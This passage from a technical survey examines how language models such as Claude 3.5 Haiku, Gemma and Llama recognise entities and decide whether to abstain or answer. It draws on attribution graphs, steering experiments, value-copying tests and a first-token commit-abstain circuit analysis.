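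Steering was less effective on the Jordan question. Forcing up the "can't answer" features produced an apology only about half the time, even at 20 times their ordinary activation. Forcing down the "known answer" features made the model sound unsure but did not make it apologise. Forcing up the "unknown name" features had no useful effect. The "can't answer" group stayed at 8% of its level on the Batkin question, and Lindsey and colleagues report that stronger steering broke the model before it abstained. One explanation that fits the graph is that the Jordan features inhibit "can't answer" directly, so extra evidence that the name is unfamiliar can't overcome them.

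The "unknown name" features therefore seem necessary for the model to abstain on Batkin, at least when the researchers force them far below zero, but not sufficient to make it abstain on Jordan. In this respect, the experiments support the known-entity part of the account better than the unknown-entity part.

### A recognised researcher and a paper he didn't write

The questions about academic papers test the account on an error the model makes on its own. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer the question about Josh Batson, and the graph for that question looked much like the one for Batkin. The "can't answer" features received input from the conversation format and from two features that appear to represent unknown names, and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active.

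The effect of forcing those "known answer" features on depended on how strongly they were activated. At five times their ordinary activation, the model wrote that Batson was a researcher with several papers, then that it couldn't confidently cite a title. At 15 times, it called him an American author and credited him with a work on ethical business decisions called "The Batson Principle". Even at five times, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" groups had both fallen to 10% of their reference level or lower. The model began as if to answer but still declined halfway through the sentence, and a graph traced from the first token can't explain that later abstention.

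On the question about Andrej Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active without steering, though weakly compared with the Jordan question. They inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and the model named a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write, "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited these recognition features by up to ten times their ordinary activation, the default features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer.

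Here the model knows the entity but not the attribute. To answer correctly, it needs to know both who the person is and what he wrote. Recognising the name provides only the first, but it was enough to turn off the features that would have stopped the model from guessing. The graph seems to contain no check for whether a title was available. Weak activation of the known-entity features was also enough, so if recognition comes in degrees, a half-familiar name could switch off the default while supplying few facts.

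Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes such a misfire as the model recognising a name but knowing nothing else about the person. This overstates the model's ignorance of Karpathy. The model apparently drew on the fact that he works on deep learning, which is why its guess was plausible. His case therefore resembles the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues describe.

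After naming the ImageNet paper, the unsteered model added that others had primarily written it, then offered "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. So the model could recall one of his papers, at least after a sentence or two about him. Lindsey and colleagues read the first answer as a failure to recognise that the model didn't know. But the model may have known the fact and retrieved the wrong title first, in which case an apology would also have been a mistake. Their experiment can't distinguish these readings, because the graph covers only the start of the reply.

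In the steered apology, the model said that it couldn't name a paper without more context about which papers the user meant, but it praised Karpathy's many influential papers in the same reply. Inhibiting recognition made the model decline without accurately explaining what it lacked, since the reason it gave was an unclear question rather than missing knowledge.

Lindsey and colleagues leave open what the "known answer" features respond to. They describe the features as quite general and not limited to familiar names, and suspect that the circuits that detect whether the model knows an answer may be separate from the ones that compute it. If so, the model could register an answer as known but fail to produce it, or the reverse, on any question, though this is easiest to see with familiar names.

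### Role-play and difficult sums

A later experiment used no names. In a short piece in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Isaac Kauvar told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. When it was told that it was a graduate student, or given no role, it correctly answered $3\sqrt{3}$.

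In Kauvar's graph, features for "preschool student" feed into features for young children, although the instruction never mentions an age or the word "child". Those feed into features for speaking as a child, which increase the activity of features for "I don't know". A separate feature, which responds to problems that can't easily be solved, also influences the "unknown answer" pathway. It is active for the graduate student too, so difficulty alone doesn't make the model decline. It isn't active for the square root of 25, which the pretend preschooler answers. When Kauvar increased its activity on that question, the preschooler became more likely to decline.

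The model can do the sum, so it isn't declining for lack of knowledge. But the result means that features for not knowing have inputs besides recognition, such as the character the model is playing and the apparent difficulty of the question. So $d$ in the formula above needn't be constant. The evidence is thinner than in the main paper. Kauvar bases the account on one graph, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the updates like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Kauvar also doesn't show that the "unknown answer" features are the same as the "can't answer" features in the Batkin graph.

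### Comparison with the Gemma latents

Lindsey and colleagues present their findings as corroborating those of Ferrando and colleagues, and the two studies agree on the main point that abstention depends on recognition. Their results differ on whether steering the "known" or the "unknown" representations has more effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity direction had by far the larger effect on abstention. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, activating the "known answer" features readily led the model to invent sports, but activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question produced no abstention.

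Differences in method could explain some of this. Ferrando and colleagues added a single direction and counted abstentions over many questions, whereas Lindsey and colleagues changed hand-picked groups of features and examined one question at a time. The two studies also set their steering strengths on different scales, so we can't directly compare the models from these results.

The two accounts could also describe the same mechanism. A latent that fires on names the model can't recall facts about might do so because something detected unfamiliarity, or because it fires on every name unless recognition suppresses it. Either cause would produce the same pattern of firing on known and unknown players, so Ferrando and colleagues' search can't distinguish them. An attribution graph can, because it shows which inputs to the latent are positive and which are negative.

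Some evidence counts against a simple default in Gemma 2 2B. Its unknown-entity latent fired on only about half of the songs released after the model's training data ended. A latent that is on for every name until recognition suppresses it should have fired on nearly all of them. However, the model may not treat song titles as names, so invented surnames would make a fairer test.

The two accounts also explain invented answers differently. If a latent raises abstention when active, the model guesses because that latent was inactive. If declining is the default, the model guesses because other features inhibited that default, as the graph for the Karpathy question suggests. A developer who wanted fewer invented answers would strengthen the latent in the first case and make the inhibiting features harder to trigger in the second. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examines how answering and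 abstaining compete at the first token.

### Limits and attempts to replicate

The account of recognition rests on four questions put to Claude 3.5 Haiku, about Batkin, Jordan, Batson and Karpathy. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. They describe these examples as existence proofs, which show that the mechanism operates in these cases but don't guarantee that it operates in others. The examples don't show how often the model abstains on unfamiliar names by this route, or how often its invented answers come from misfires of this kind.

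The method is limited to short prompts because it takes so much human effort. Anthropic says in its summary that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours, and that even then the method captures only a fraction of the computation. Each graph explains one token, but a paragraph about a basketball player has perhaps a hundred, and the model could abstain at many of them.

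Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a library that lets other researchers draw these graphs for open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that people had made more than 7,000 graphs on one public site. The findings they list from small open models include two-step reasoning about state capitals and features that track the ends of clauses, but not a default of declining to answer. They add that mechanisms found in small models are often less exciting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

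The closest attempt is an informal post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, which used the base model and so could find no default to inhibit. It identified 4,697 features that were active for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but inactive for the same sentence about Michael Batkin, then boosted all of them on the Batkin sentence. Boosting them to twice their ordinary activation raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. At five times, the probability fell to 1.6% and the model began to produce unrelated words.

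The post calls these entity-recognition features, but they presumably include features for basketball and everything else the model associates with Jordan. Boosting them may have given Batkin some of Jordan's attributes without making him seem familiar. The model would have named a sport anyway, since its top prediction before the change was golf. The post's controls suggest that the signal is diffuse. On the Jordan sentence, removing the Jordan-only features lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, about as much as removing the same number of random features. Removing the 106 features active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the unknown names had less effect than removing random ones. The post does not settle whether this reflects a real difference between the models or its use of a simpler kind of transcoder.

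*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* shows why a strong effect on abstention alone doesn't identify a mechanism like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Steering a single SAE feature didn't change how well the model's abstentions matched what it knew. Removing 200 features had a much larger effect than removing 200 random ones and at first seemed to succeed, but a second model's check of the answers found that wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77% and correct ones had fallen from 8% to 0%. Removing a default of declining might increase wrong answers, but it shouldn't eliminate the correct ones.

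No one appears to have published a replication of the inhibited default in a chat-trained open model, and none of the work above examines a Claude model newer than 3.5 Haiku. The restriction to one token may be easier to overcome. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to suicidal ideation, builds graphs for several tokens across a whole reply, then merges them by ranking features by their average importance across those tokens. The same procedure could track the "can't answer" features through a paragraph about an unfamiliar player, including the points where the model invents a teammate.

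## Whether models use the recognition signal when they abstain

Ferrando and colleagues call their recognition directions "causally relevant" because adding them to the residual stream can make a chat model decline to answer. This shows that abstention is sensitive to the directions, but Premise 2 requires that the model's own abstentions depend on the signal without steering. The steering result doesn't establish this, because a large intervention can change behaviour through a route the model never uses on its own.

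### Four claims about one signal

Che and Li separate four claims that are easy to run together. Applied to recognition, they are:

1. Association: the signal takes different values on known and unknown names.
2. Control: steering the signal changes how often the model abstains.
3. Sufficiency: giving a known name the signal's value from an unknown name is enough to make the model abstain.
4. Use: the model's own abstentions depend on the signal.

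Most of the evidence so far supports association or control. The search for latents in Gemma and Llama and the probes in Bielik support association, and the steering experiments support control. *Where Confabulation Lives*, by Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, also supports control. They extracted directions linked to invented facts about unknown entities and found that steering along them could change a model's behaviour with little disruption.

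The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku comes a little closer to testing whether the model uses the signal, because an attribution graph traces influence at the activations that features actually have on a prompt. But the graph describes a replacement model, and in the experiments on Haiku itself, Lindsey and colleagues multiplied feature activations by five to twenty. Setting the "known answer" features on the Batkin question to the level they reach on the Jordan question would have tested whether that level is enough to make the model answer.

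### Copying values between prompts

Che and Li test sufficiency and use by copying a signal's value from one prompt into the model's run on another. For example, in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the residual stream at the entity token over a set of unknown names and subtracted the average over known names. This gives a known-unknown direction, and a name's value is how far its vector extends along this direction. They then paired 400 questions about other known entities with 400 questions of the same type about unknown ones. Llama abstained on 120 of the first group and 299 of the second, and the difference of 179 is the natural contrast.

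Installation gives each known name the value of its unknown partner. Abstentions on the known-entity questions rose from 120 to 280, so the installed value reproduced most of the contrast:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{280 - 120}{299 - 120} = \frac{160}{179} \approx 0.89.$$

Removal does the reverse and gives each unknown name the value of its known partner. Abstentions on the unknown-entity questions barely fell:

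$$\rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{299 - 287}{299 - 120} = \frac{12}{179} \approx 0.07.$$

Downstream rescue starts with an edit earlier in the network. At layer 12, Che and Li moved each unknown name to the average value of the known names, which lowered abstentions from 299 to 249. With that edit still in place, they restored the layer 15 direction to its original value. If the earlier edit works by changing this direction, restoring it should bring the abstentions back. Few came back:

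$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{262 - 249}{299 - 249} = \frac{13}{50} = 0.26.$$

Che and Li measure sufficiency by installation, and use by the larger of the removal and rescue effects. They need both removal and rescue because either one alone can miss a signal that the model relies on. If two components carry the same information, removing one changes little, but restoring one after an edit has damaged both can bring abstention back. If abstention needs both components, removing one stops it, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

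Each copied value comes from a real prompt, but the edited vector may be one that no prompt produces, because everything except that value comes from the other name.

### The two Gemma latents at ordinary values

Che and Li applied these tests to the known-entity and unknown-entity latents of Gemma 2 2B. Both association and control hold up on held-out entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction ($\alpha = 400$) from the entity token to the end of the prompt raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. This is less than the near-universal abstention in the original experiment, partly because of the scoring. Che and Li used a language model to classify the responses, and it counted any response that supplied an answer as an answer, even if it included disclaimers. The phrase-matching rule from the original study would have counted 92% of the same steered responses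 as abstentions.

Che and Li next varied only the size of the intervention. On 400 new questions about unknown entities, they set the unknown-entity latent, at the entity token alone, to either an ordinary target of 15.5 or a high target of 117.8. The ordinary target is near the 95th percentile of the values the latent takes without intervention. The high target is the value the published steering produces, and is nearly four times the largest unedited value. Without an edit, the model abstained on 37.0% of the questions. The ordinary target raised this to 38.5%, a change well within the statistical uncertainty, and the high target raised it to 49.0%.

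The high target gained only 12 points, while the published steering gained 46, although both push the latent to about the same value at the name. The published steering also pushes every token after the name, so about three quarters of its effect seems to come from those later tokens, even though Ferrando and colleagues selected the latent based on how it fires at the entity token.

Paired copying gave similarly small effects. Che and Li used 148 pairs of questions, on which the model abstained 45 times for known entities and 86 times for unknown ones, a difference of 41. Copying in the unknown-entity latent's values produced five more abstentions, or 12% of that difference, and copying in the known-entity latent's values produced two more, or 5%. Removal eliminated 7% of the difference for the unknown-entity latent and 20% for the known-entity latent. None of these four effects is clearly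 different from zero, but the sample is small, and the interval for copying in the unknown-entity latent's values extends up to 34%. The size of the edits explains much of the gap between copying and steering. The latent's value differs by 4.6 on average between the two names in a pair, while the published steering shifts it by about 113, roughly 25 times as far.

Aliases make it possible to test the known-entity latent without using unknown entities. Che and Li asked the same questions about 500 entities, once with a common name and once with a rare alias, and accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the entire residual stream vector from the common name into the rare-name prompt recovered almost all of that gain (10.6 points), but copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The copied vector therefore contains what helps the model retrieve the fact,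 but this latent doesn't carry it. The experiment measured accuracy, not abstention, so it is only indirect evidence about premise 2.

Che and Li ran two checks to see whether their test gave small numbers only because it was insensitive. In the first, they built a direction from prompts that told Gemma either to answer or to refuse, and set it to its average value on the refusal prompts. Refusals rose by 29 points on 100 held-out prompts, so an edit at an ordinary value can have a large effect. In the second, they used features that other researchers had linked to verb agreement in Pythia 70M, a very small open model that prefers "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". They copied 147 features at six places in the network. Installation and removal each accounted for about 0.95 of the natural contrast, and rescue reversed 0.88 of the upstream effect.

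The same check showed that it matters how a value is written into the model. A second method matched the requested feature values far more closely, yet installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the SAE's description of it, so an edit that matches the feature values more closely can be less faithful to what the model does.

### Whole directions in Llama and Gemma

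The latents might perform poorly because the SAE split recognition up badly. If so, a direction built from all the activity at the entity token should do better. Che and Li therefore built known-unknown directions, and found opposite patterns in the two models. The table gives installation and removal as fractions of the natural contrast, and rescue as a fraction of the upstream effect.

| Signal | Model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
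|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |
| Known-unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known-unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Agreement features | Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

In Llama, installing the direction's value is nearly enough to cause abstention, but removing the direction leaves the abstention rate about the same. In Gemma, removing the direction reduces abstention a good deal, but installing its value alone produces little abstention. The uncertainty intervals for installation and removal don't overlap in either model, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between their effects.

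The results in both models could be explained by two signals that affect abstention. In Llama, either signal may be enough to make the model abstain, with an unknown name setting off both. Installing one in a known-name prompt would then cause abstention, but removing one from an unknown-name prompt would leave the other in place. In Gemma, abstention may require both signals, so installing one would do little and removing one would stop it. The rescue results fit this explanation, since rescue has a larger effect than removal in Llama and a much smaller one in Gemma. Che and Li don't test this explanation directly, but they suggest that later components may compensate for an edit, which would make both models look less dependent on the direction than they are.

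Both models also abstained on about 30% of the questions about known entities. Some of these questions may be about attributes the model couldn't recall, since an entity counts as "known" if the model gets just two attributes right. A recognition signal wouldn't explain those abstentions even if it explained the whole natural contrast.

### Directions that detect and directions that steer

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* argues that recognition and abstention are separate in a stronger sense, because the directions that detect invented entities are almost at right angles to the direction that produces refusals. The researchers put 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real things to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. A linear probe separated the two sets perfectly from layer 5 onwards. The detecting and refusing directions had a cosine of 0.12,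 an angle of about 83 degrees.

The researchers built both directions from short lists of words. A model's last step has one row of weights for each token, which points in the direction that makes that token more likely. For the detecting direction, they averaged the rows for "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This" and subtracted the average for "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1". For the refusing direction, they averaged the rows for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" and subtracted the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", which raises the cosine between them, but "It" is added in one and subtracted in the other, which lowers it. The cosine of 0.12 therefore depends partly on the choice of words. It stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models, but the lists were the same each time.

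The researchers computed a second detecting direction without hand-picked words, as the difference between the model's average activations on invented and real entities. Its cosine with the refusing direction, which still came from the word list, was −0.06, close to what two random directions would give.

The stimuli also have a weakness: names such as Karvistan and Pyrithanium look invented, so the perfect detection may be partly due to spelling. The researchers respond that one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993, which is harder to explain by spelling.

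The steering results are less clear-cut than the title. Pushing along the activation-based direction made the model invent more answers, and amplifying an SAE feature that fires on unrecognised names did not change refusals, even at 50 times. But pushing along the hand-picked detecting direction cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%. The researchers then rotated that direction 15 degrees towards the refusing one. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible fabrications such as the Treaty of Valmora, while the model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real entities. A comparison on 20 invented entities found no clear difference between 15 degrees and the other angles they tried.

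The angle also doesn't settle whether a model uses its recognition signal. Llama 3.2 1B had a similar angle between the two directions (a cosine of 0.20), yet it refused every question about invented entities and answered those about real ones. The researchers conclude that the information must reach the output by a route their directions don't capture, and they warn against using the cosine to predict whether steering will work. Later layers can convert activity along one direction into activity along another, so one direction can influence the other even if the two don't coincide.

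There is also a statistical reason to expect such angles. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, study a family of directions

$$\mathbf{w}_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu},$$

where $\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the difference between the average vectors of two groups, $\Sigma$ describes how much vectors vary within each group, and $\lambda$ sets how much that variation counts. With a very large $\lambda$, the direction is the plain difference between the averages. With a small one, it discounts the dimensions in which members of the same group vary a lot, which usually makes it a better detector.

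Suppose representations have two dimensions, and unknown names differ from known ones by 1 unit in the first and 5 in the second, but the second has ten times the standard deviation. The difference between the averages is $(1, 5)$. The best detector weights each dimension by the difference divided by the variance, which gives $(1, 0.05)$, so it mostly ignores the second dimension. The two directions are about 76 degrees apart, although both describe the same two groups. Turning a known name into a typical unknown one still requires moving it along $(1, 5)$.

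Sadeghi and Becker tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, comparing directions at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best detecting directions reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, but the directions that steered best were closer to the plain difference. On truthfulness, the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the plain difference. The gap was smaller for a third concept, whether the model can answer the question. For that concept, the best detector steered less strongly than the plain difference in Llama and about equally well in the other two models.

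### Steering familiarity up and down

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* reports the most complete control so far. Brzezinka used Gemma 4 12B, the only model tested for abstention that ever abstained, and computed a familiarity direction from 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented Polish athletes. Brzezinka then added this direction to the residual stream at layer 30 at every token while the model answered, using 13 strengths.

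Steering the model towards unfamiliarity raised abstention on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering it towards familiarity lowered abstention on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent invented biographies instead. Abstention changed steadily in both directions as the steering strength increased. The checks for empty, repetitive or garbled text flagged none of the steered answers. Steering along random directions of the same length never produced an abstention and often garbled the output.

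The push was also smaller than in the Gemma 2 experiments. Brzezinka scaled it by the typical size of one entry in the residual stream vector, which has 3,840 entries. The push that produced 100% abstention works out to about 39% of the vector's length, and the one that eliminated abstention to about 13%. Ferrando and colleagues used about 200%, though they applied it at fewer tokens. Brzezinka doesn't report how these pushes compare with the natural range of the familiarity direction, so the experiment supports the claim that the direction can control abstention but leaves open whether its natural variation is sufficient to do so.

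Gemma 4's abstentions on the unsteered questions are mixed evidence that it uses the recognition signal. Among well-known athletes, a familiarity measure predicted which ones the model would decline to discuss, with an AUROC of 0.955. Among obscure and invented athletes, the AUROC was about 0.6, which could be due to chance. Steering along familiarity eliminated abstention in those groups too, so a direction can completely control a behaviour even where its ordinary variation is a poor predictor of when the behaviour occurs.

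Activations in the late layers predicted those abstentions much better. Brzezinka could use them to identify which obscure and invented athletes the model would decline to answer about, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. A refusal direction from layer 44 had a cosine of only −0.14 with familiarity. Pushing activations against the refusal direction roughly halved abstention on obscure and invented athletes, but pushing along it did not change abstention on well-known ones. Familiarity affected abstention much more than this angle might suggest, which is another reason not to read too much into the nearly right angles in Gemma 2 2B.

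Brzezinka cautions that the steering was applied to every token, including those the model was writing, so it doesn't isolate the signal at the end of the question. The steering was also tested on the same athletes used to define the direction. The direction still separated known from unfamiliar names for held-out athletes, but the steering wasn't repeated on them.

Abstention also varied with the kind of entity. On a larger set of questions, Gemma 4 declined to answer 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real people and 3% of the time when asked about cities. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models never declined in 1,600 answers each, although a probe could distinguish real from invented names in all three. These three models therefore have the recognition signal, but there is no abstention for it to explain.

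### Uncertain and confident errors

If a model abstains because it lacks knowledge, steering towards abstention should help most where the model is wrong. Sadeghi and Becker found that the effect depends on the kind of error. They gave their three models 4,000 factual questions, allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and recorded each model's most likely answer and five random samples. They called an error uncertain if none of the six answers was correct and the wrong answer appeared in at most two of the five samples. They called an error confident if the wrong answer appeared in at least four. They then steered along a direction for "unknown", from the last token of the question onwards.

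The table shows how much abstention rose, in percentage points. The last column shows the effect of a random direction that disturbed the model equally on unrelated text.

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers | Uncertain errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Steering mostly changed answers that were already unstable. A push in a random direction also changed some of these, and a stronger push changed more, so uncertain answers are fairly easy to change. Confident errors hardly changed. These probably include errors like the one about Karpathy's paper, where the model draws on real associations, but Sadeghi and Becker sorted errors by how consistently the model repeated them and did not check whether it recognised the names.

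Their direction also mixes recognition with abstention. They computed it as the average over questions with no correct answer among the six, minus the average over questions with at least one. Because the models abstain often, abstentions made up 82% of the first group in Llama, 92% in Qwen and 68% in Gemma. The direction therefore partly separates questions the model is about to decline from those it is about to get right. Its effect on uncertain errors supports the claim that it controls abstention, but is weaker evidence that recognition is behind this control.

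When Sadeghi and Becker steered only the questions that a probe flagged, the loss of correct answers to abstention in Llama fell from 7 points to 2, while 65% of the gain on uncertain errors remained. In Qwen, the loss fell from 3 points to 0.8, and 84% of the gain remained. The researchers themselves connected the probe to the decision to abstain, so the result shows that the information is useful but not that the model uses it.

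### A signal spread over latents, tokens and layers

Most of these tests edit one direction at one token in one layer. If a model spreads recognition over many latents, tokens and layers, the effect of each edit will understate how much the model relies on it. This is a plausible explanation for the small effects Che and Li found, and some of their own results support it.

The best explanation for the weakest results is that the recognition signal is spread over latents. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-unknown direction did better than either latent on both installation and removal, and in the alias experiment the full vector produced a benefit that the known-entity latent didn't. The latents can detect recognition while holding only a small part of what affects the answer.

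Removal may have done so little in Llama because the signal is spread over many tokens and layers. In Gemma, Che and Li lowered refusals by 6 points when they set the value along their refusal direction to its average on answered prompts at one token and layer, and by 45 points when they deleted the direction at every token and layer. Similarly, the weight edit by Ferrando and colleagues reduced abstention much more than copying values at the name did, although the effect of such a broad edit can't be credited to recognition alone.

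The reply is harder to defend for Gemma's known-unknown direction, which combines the activity of all the latents at its token. Installing this direction reproduced only 0.27 of the contrast, so using more latents at that site wouldn't obviously help, although using other tokens and layers might.

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* tested many latents together in Qwen3.6 27B, which is much larger than the other models here. The best single latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, and a probe on the whole vector reached 0.887, a difference the study's sample was too small to confirm. One latent may therefore detect recognition nearly as well as the whole vector at that layer. Yet neither steering that latent nor removing 200 latents together made abstention match whether the entity was known, and the removal eliminated the correct answers about known entities.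 If those latents carried recognition, removing them should have made the model abstain more on known entities or less on unknown ones, and it's not obvious why it would lose every correct answer. This is hard to interpret because the model answered only 8% of the questions about "known" entities correctly before any edit.

The spread of the signal across many places also can't explain why the largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models never abstain. A probe can read the signal in those models, but however many places hold it, the models don't use it to say "I don't know". Confident errors are a similar problem. When Sadeghi and Becker steered along a whole direction at every token from the end of the question onwards, abstention on those errors rose by no more than 5 points, though they edited only one layer.

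Finally, the reply doesn't make the published steering result evidence that models use the recognition signal. The rise from 33% to 79% required values that the latent never reached without steering, and such values might affect a model with a widely spread signal for reasons unrelated to recognition.

The reply could be tested with a method like that of the agreement experiment, in which Che and Li recovered nearly the whole contrast by editing 147 features at six places. A similar test for recognition would copy ordinary values at more and more tokens and layers, starting from the name. Copying the full vector everywhere would succeed trivially, because the model would then be processing the other question. The test would therefore need to measure how few sites are enough, and whether they lie at the name or at the tokens after it.

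## How the choice to answer or abstain is made at the first token

On a short question, the first token of a model's reply usually determines whether the model abstains. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* studies this choice separately from the recognition of names. It looks for the parts of a model that push the first token towards an answer and the parts that push it towards "I don't know", using ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families.

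### The commit-abstain margin

The researchers put 17 tokens that open statements of ignorance, such as "I", "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Insufficient", into an abstention set $\mathcal{A}$. They collected these tokens from the models' own replies and had crowd workers check them. All other tokens belong to the commitment set $\mathcal{C}$. For a prompt $x$, the commit-abstain margin is the best score in one set minus the best score in the other:

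$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x),$$

where $z_t(x)$ is the score that the model gives token $t$ as the first token of its reply. A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering, and a negative one that it leans towards abstaining.

Suppose a user asks which team Wilson Brown played for, and the model scores "He" at 14.0, "Wilson" at 13.2, "I" at 15.2 and "Unfortunately" at 12.6. The margin is $14.0 - 15.2 = -1.2$, so the model leans towards abstaining. Probability grows exponentially with score, so "I" is about $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$ times as likely as "He". In the study, the smallest Qwen model had a margin of +3.25 on a question that has no known answer, which made its best answering token about 26 times as likely as its best abstaining token.

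The models in this study always wrote the highest-scoring token, so the sign of the margin necessarily shows which set the first token came from. In testing, the first token also predicted whether the rest of the reply answered or abstained for 97.6% of questions. In most of the exceptions, the model began with an answer and then switched to abstaining.

### Answerable and unanswerable questions

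The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, half of them answerable. KUQ's unanswerable questions are ones that nobody can answer, such as unsolved problems and questions about the future. SQuAD 2.0 supplies a passage with each question, and for the unanswerable ones the passage doesn't contain the answer. MuSiQue's questions require facts from several documents, and for the unanswerable ones one of those documents is missing. None of the three benchmarks was designed to ask about unfamiliar people or works.

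The table averages the results over the ten models.

| Benchmark | AUROC of the margin | Unanswerable questions where the model leans towards answering | Answerable questions where it leans towards abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |
| All three | 0.81 | 27% | 29% |

The AUROC was above 0.5 for every model on every benchmark, ranging from 0.640 for Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.913 for Qwen 3.5 9B on MuSiQue. The models therefore have some information about whether they can answer, but they lean towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

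The researchers concentrate on these unsupported answers, but the models lean the wrong way slightly more often on answerable questions. MuSiQue has the best separation between answerable and unanswerable questions, but also the most unnecessary abstention. On that dataset, Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards answering only 1.6% of the unanswerable questions, but towards abstaining on 74% of the answerable ones. A model can therefore rank questions well and still set the threshold for answering in the wrong place.

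### Finding the components by gating

Each attention head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so the margin splits into one contribution per component:

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x), \qquad v_k(x) = (\mathbf{u}_{c^*} - \mathbf{u}_{a^*}) \cdot \mathbf{c}_k(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{c}_k$ is the output of component $k$, $\mathbf{u}_{c^*}$ and $\mathbf{u}_{a^*}$ are the weights that score the best answering and abstaining tokens, and $\kappa$ collects the remaining terms. A component with $v_k = 2$ directly adds 2 to the margin. (The split treats the model's final rescaling of the vector as fixed.)

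These direct contributions miss any component that works by influencing later ones. To include such effects, the researchers attached a gate to each of the 72 to 87 most promising components in every model. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the component's output. They left the model's weights alone and tuned only the gates, in three steps:

1. They tuned all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
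2. Starting from that result, they kept tuning while also pushing every gate open. If a gate stayed closed anyway, its component was making the separation worse.
3. Starting again from the result of step 1, they pushed every gate closed instead. If a gate stayed open anyway, the separation depended on its component.

The researchers call components whose gates stayed closed in step 2 abstention-promoting, and those whose gates stayed open in step 3 commitment-promoting. They discarded components that only followed the pressure, along with any that didn't get the same label in at least 8 of 10 runs. The remaining components form the commit-abstain circuit, which contains 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. About a quarter of the circuit's components are MLPs. The contributions of the circuit's components gave the correct sign of the margin on 88% of test questions,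 and most of the misses had margins close to zero. In three models, the researchers repeated the search with two and four times as many candidates and found at most two more components of each kind.

The labels "abstention-promoting" and "commitment-promoting" are easy to misread because they depend on how a component's contribution to the margin differs between answerable and unanswerable questions. The researchers give the example of a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards answering in both cases, but counts as abstention-promoting because closing its gate improves the separation. A component that subtracts 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones would tend to count as commitment-promoting, even though it pushes towards abstaining more strongly on unanswerable questions, as a good abstention signal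 should.

### Early commitment and late correction

The researchers describe how commitment to answering builds up in the earlier layers, while abstention signals arrive later and are often too weak to reverse it. The most direct evidence comes from adding up contributions to the margin layer by layer. On unanswerable questions, the running total rose through the first 80% of the layers whether the model answered or abstained. It then fell sharply when the model abstained. When the model answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers and then fell, but not enough to turn negative.

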